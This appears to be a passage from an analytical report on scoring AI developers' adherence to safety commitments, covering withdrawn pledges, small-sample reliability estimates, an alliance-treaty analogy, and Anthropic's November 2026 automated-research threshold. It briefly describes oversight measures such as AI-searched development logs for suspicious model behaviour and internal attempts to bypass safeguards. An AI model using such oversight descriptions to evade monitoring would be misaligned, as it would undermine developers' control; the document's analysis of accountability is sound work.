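The most useful choice is to leave withdrawn commitments out of the main score and publish a second score beside it that counts them as broken. The scorer should also list each withdrawn commitment with its cost band and withdrawal date. In the example record, OpenAI has withdrawn one of its four commitments, Anthropic one of three, Google one of two, and xAI neither of its two.

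Any scoring rule should treat O4 and A1 the same way. Both commitments were open-ended, and each company published its change and now makes some of its restraint depend on competitors. Anthropic's change received more criticism, but that alone doesn't make it a worse breach.

### Whether open withdrawal is a breach

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy's own terms always let the company revise it. Karnofsky says he saw the first version as something to improve on. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and in its introduction to them METR suggested an escape clause. It would let a developer continue if rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks, provided the developer openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe.

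Governments often leave agreements without violating them. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the following June. Many people thought the withdrawal was unwise, but it followed the treaty's terms.

The opposing argument is that a promise to pause is useful only if it still applies when pausing becomes unattractive. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that the pledge ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea. If he is right, the pledge gave outsiders little assurance beyond their existing trust in those leaders. Another commenter said people had relied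 on the pledge when making career decisions.

Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had earlier told a critic that the policy was clear about when the company would pause. He defended that statement, saying he had meant that the text was clear at the time, not that it would never change. This is a real distinction, but most people who hear a company "commit" to something expect more than a description of its current plans.

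Anthropic also changed the whole policy instead of invoking its exception for competitors. Karnofsky considered writing the new policy and holding it back until the company needed the exception. He decided against this partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow, and because he thought a last-minute change would send a worse signal to other developers. Both reasons are sensible, but outsiders can check whether the stated conditions of an exception have been met, and they have nothing similar to check when a company uses a general right to rewrite its policy.

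"Withdrawn" is a better code for A1 than "broken" because Anthropic announced the change, followed its revision procedure and had not declared a test. But the pledge should earn no credit for the years it was in force. Anthropic benefited from being seen as a company that would pause, but it never had to pause.

A scorer could make the rule stricter by adding a notice period. For example, a withdrawal could count as a breach if a situation that would have tested the commitment arose within a year. This would discourage developers from deleting promises at the last minute while still letting them correct old mistakes. But a scorer might have to wait a year to code a withdrawal, and someone would have to judge whether the deleted promise would have applied to the situation.

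A notice period would also help decide how to count A3, Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic decided in March 2025, about two months before it released Claude Opus 4, not to keep a general commitment of this kind because its thresholds no longer came in neat levels. Excluding A3 as withdrawn would raise Anthropic's score to 100%, but under a one-year notice rule A3 counts as broken and the range stays at 50% to 100%.

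### How little a few tests prove

A perfect score can rest on very little evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have each had only one commitment tested in the high cost band (O1 and A2, respectively), and each kept it.

A simple way to estimate the chance that a developer will keep its next promise is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every level of reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After some tests, the estimate is:

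chance of keeping the next promise = (promises kept + 1) / (tests + 2)

After one success in one test, this gives 2/3. The estimate is moderate because a developer that keeps only a third of its promises could easily have kept the first one.

If a developer keeps each promise with probability p and has kept all n tested so far, the 95% lower bound on p is the value that would give this record a 5% chance of occurring, so pⁿ = 0.05. After a single test the bound is only 5%, so one kept promise can't rule out, at this standard, that the developer breaks more than nine in ten.

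| Promises kept in a row | Estimated chance of keeping the next | 95% lower bound on reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 22% |
| 3 | 80% | 37% |
| 10 | 92% | 74% |
| 29 | 97% | 90% |

A developer would need to keep 29 expensive commitments in a row before a scorer could be 95% confident that it keeps at least 90% of such commitments. No company is likely to face 29 separate billion-dollar tests, so scorers will not be able to establish high reliability on expensive commitments just by counting successes.

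The middle column also depends on the prior. A uniform prior is equivalent to having already seen one kept promise and one broken one. If a sceptic starts as if they had seen one kept and three broken, a single kept promise raises the estimate only to 40%. With so few tests, the starting assumption can affect the estimate more than what the developer did.

#### Borrowing evidence

One response is to pool evidence across companies. Combining O1 and A2 gives two successes in two expensive tests, which raises each company's estimate from 67% to 75% and its lower bound from 5% to 22%.

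Counting another company's test in full is valid only if the scorer had no reason, before seeing the outcomes, to expect one company to be more reliable than the other. The tests must also be similar enough to count as repeats. Both assumptions are doubtful here. OpenAI delayed a model after a security incident, while Anthropic refused a customer's demand. A compromise is to count the other company's test as half a test, which gives an estimate of 71%. The scorer has to choose that weight, because statistical methods that estimate it from the data need many more than four companies.

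Using cheaper commitments to predict whether a developer will keep expensive ones is riskier. Suppose OpenAI had also published 20 routine safety reports on time. If a scorer treated these and O1 as 21 equivalent tests, the formula would give a 96% chance that OpenAI would keep its next billion-dollar promise, based almost entirely on the reports.

A more careful calculation uses the Rasch model, which separates a developer's disposition from a promise's difficulty. With the difficulties assumed earlier for the cost bands (0 for low, 1.5 for middle and 3 for high), a developer that keeps 95% of its low-cost promises would keep about 49% of its high-cost ones. If the highest band is another 1.5 points harder, the developer would keep about 17% of the promises in it. A scorer who uses results from lower-cost promises to fill in for higher-cost ones therefore needs a good estimate of how much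 harder the higher-cost ones are, and there are no tests from which to make that estimate for the highest band.

### Why tested promises are not a fair sample

Military alliances have a longer record of demanding promises than AI developers do. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) compared what allies had specifically promised to do in a war with what they did. They found that states had honoured their commitments 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1944. Earlier research had put the figure at about a quarter, but it had mostly measured whether allies fought on the same side. An ally that had promised only to stay neutral could therefore be counted as unreliable for staying neutral.

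Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, extended the period to 2003 and found a much lower rate, about 50%, mainly because states fulfilled 66% of commitments before 1945 but only 22% from 1945 on. The remaining gap of about eight points for the earlier period probably comes from newer data and different coding.

The type of promise mattered too. States honoured 78% of neutrality agreements and 74% of offensive alliances, but only 41% of defence pacts and 37% of nonaggression pacts. The burden of keeping each promise explains part of this pattern. Staying neutral is usually less burdensome than defending another state, and states often sign an offensive alliance when they already want to fight. But nonaggression pacts had the lowest rate, even though keeping one also requires only restraint.

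None of these figures measures how reliable alliances are in general, because wars do not test alliances at random. An aggressor is less likely to attack a country whose allies it expects to fight. The Soviet Union never attacked a NATO member in Europe, perhaps because the alliance's main promise was credible, so that promise went untested throughout the Cold War.

Suppose there are 1,000 alliances, half firm and half shaky. Firm allies would honour their promises 90% of the time and shaky ones 30%, for an average of 60%. If aggressors challenge 10 firm alliances and 50 shaky ones, allies would honour about 24 of the 60 promises tested, so a researcher who looked only at wars would report a rate of 40%. This kind of selection might explain part of the low rate after 1945, though alliances may also have become less reliable.

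For AI developers, selection probably works in the opposite direction, because a developer can withdraw a promise before it is tested. Suppose 100 pledges are about to come due, and developers would keep 40 and break 60. If they withdraw 45 of those 60, only 55 pledges are tested, and developers keep 40 of those. The adherence rate among tested pledges is then 73%, although developers would have kept only 40% of the original 100. Undeclared thresholds would have a similar effect if developers were slower to declare the ones they did not want to act on.

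A scorer can't correct for this without knowing what developers would have done, but can report how many commitments were withdrawn before being tested. In the example record, three of the eleven were, including every commitment in the highest cost band.

### Anthropic's November 2026 threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. Anthropic said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

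The policy sets the threshold at roughly double the pace of progress that Anthropic would see without much help from AI. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects this doubling, provided that automated research plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic's report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, says that the model itself does not appear to have met the threshold. This is compatible with the filing, because the report covers a single model and the filing covers where the company expects its research to go.

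#### When the threshold was met

Outsiders had already suspected that Anthropic was close to the threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that time. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed it. She gave this as a personal view, based on the public evidence.

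That evidence is incomplete. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had also revised the threshold in July to clarify that steady or slowing progress would not meet it, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The new definition may be better, but the revision shows that a developer can change a threshold as well as judge whether it has been met.

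Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had predicted that a company would change or ignore a threshold if its model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. Anthropic instead declared the threshold met. That fits Karnofsky's argument that honest declarations become easier once they no longer force a pause. But this is only one case, and a company selling shares to the public has legal reasons to disclose such things anyway.

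#### What the policy then requires

Anthropic's policy lists several measures for this threshold:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- systematic tests of whether its models are aligned
- internal attempts to bypass its safeguards that work better than those of the outsiders it pays to find flaws
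- published risk reports on all of this, with external review

These triggers are weaker than they look. A footnote explains that the list only summarises plans made elsewhere, and the policy describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments". Anthropic had also begun some of the work before November. It had launched the security projects by April, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it met the goal of outperforming its paid outside testers, after a comparison on safeguards against biological weapons.

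External review is a firmer promise. The policy requires it when a risk report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to assess the risk. A determination based on future models doesn't clearly trigger this requirement yet. The policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, so the next one is due by about February 2027. If it covers such a model and Anthropic redacts it heavily, the company will have to arrange a full review. That would test the promise, although keeping it would probably take little extra effort, since METR has already reviewed part of the August report.

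A delay is mandatory only if Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all competitors with similarly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risks, in which case Anthropic must match them. Both conditions depend on evidence about competitors, and the first would be hard to establish after OpenAI said in September that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models. The November determination therefore didn't test a costly commitment. A scorer should code the external review and the delay promises as untested for now.

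#### What would have happened under the old pledge

The result might have been different if A1 had still been in force. The old policy's highest threshold for AI research also concerned a dramatic acceleration of progress, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet its security requirements soon without pausing. Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026 and made its determination less than nine months later. Under a one-year notice rule, a scorer would have good grounds to count A1 as broken. The grounds are not conclusive, because the two thresholds are worded differently and the old policy had an exception for competitors.

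On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause resembles part of A1, which also covered training larger models. The current policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks this is wise. Unless one of the two situations involving competitors applied, the pause did not fulfil a commitment and does not affect the company's adherence score. A fair record would still mention the pause beside the withdrawal of A1, because it is some evidence that Anthropic will hold back a product even when no pledge requires it.
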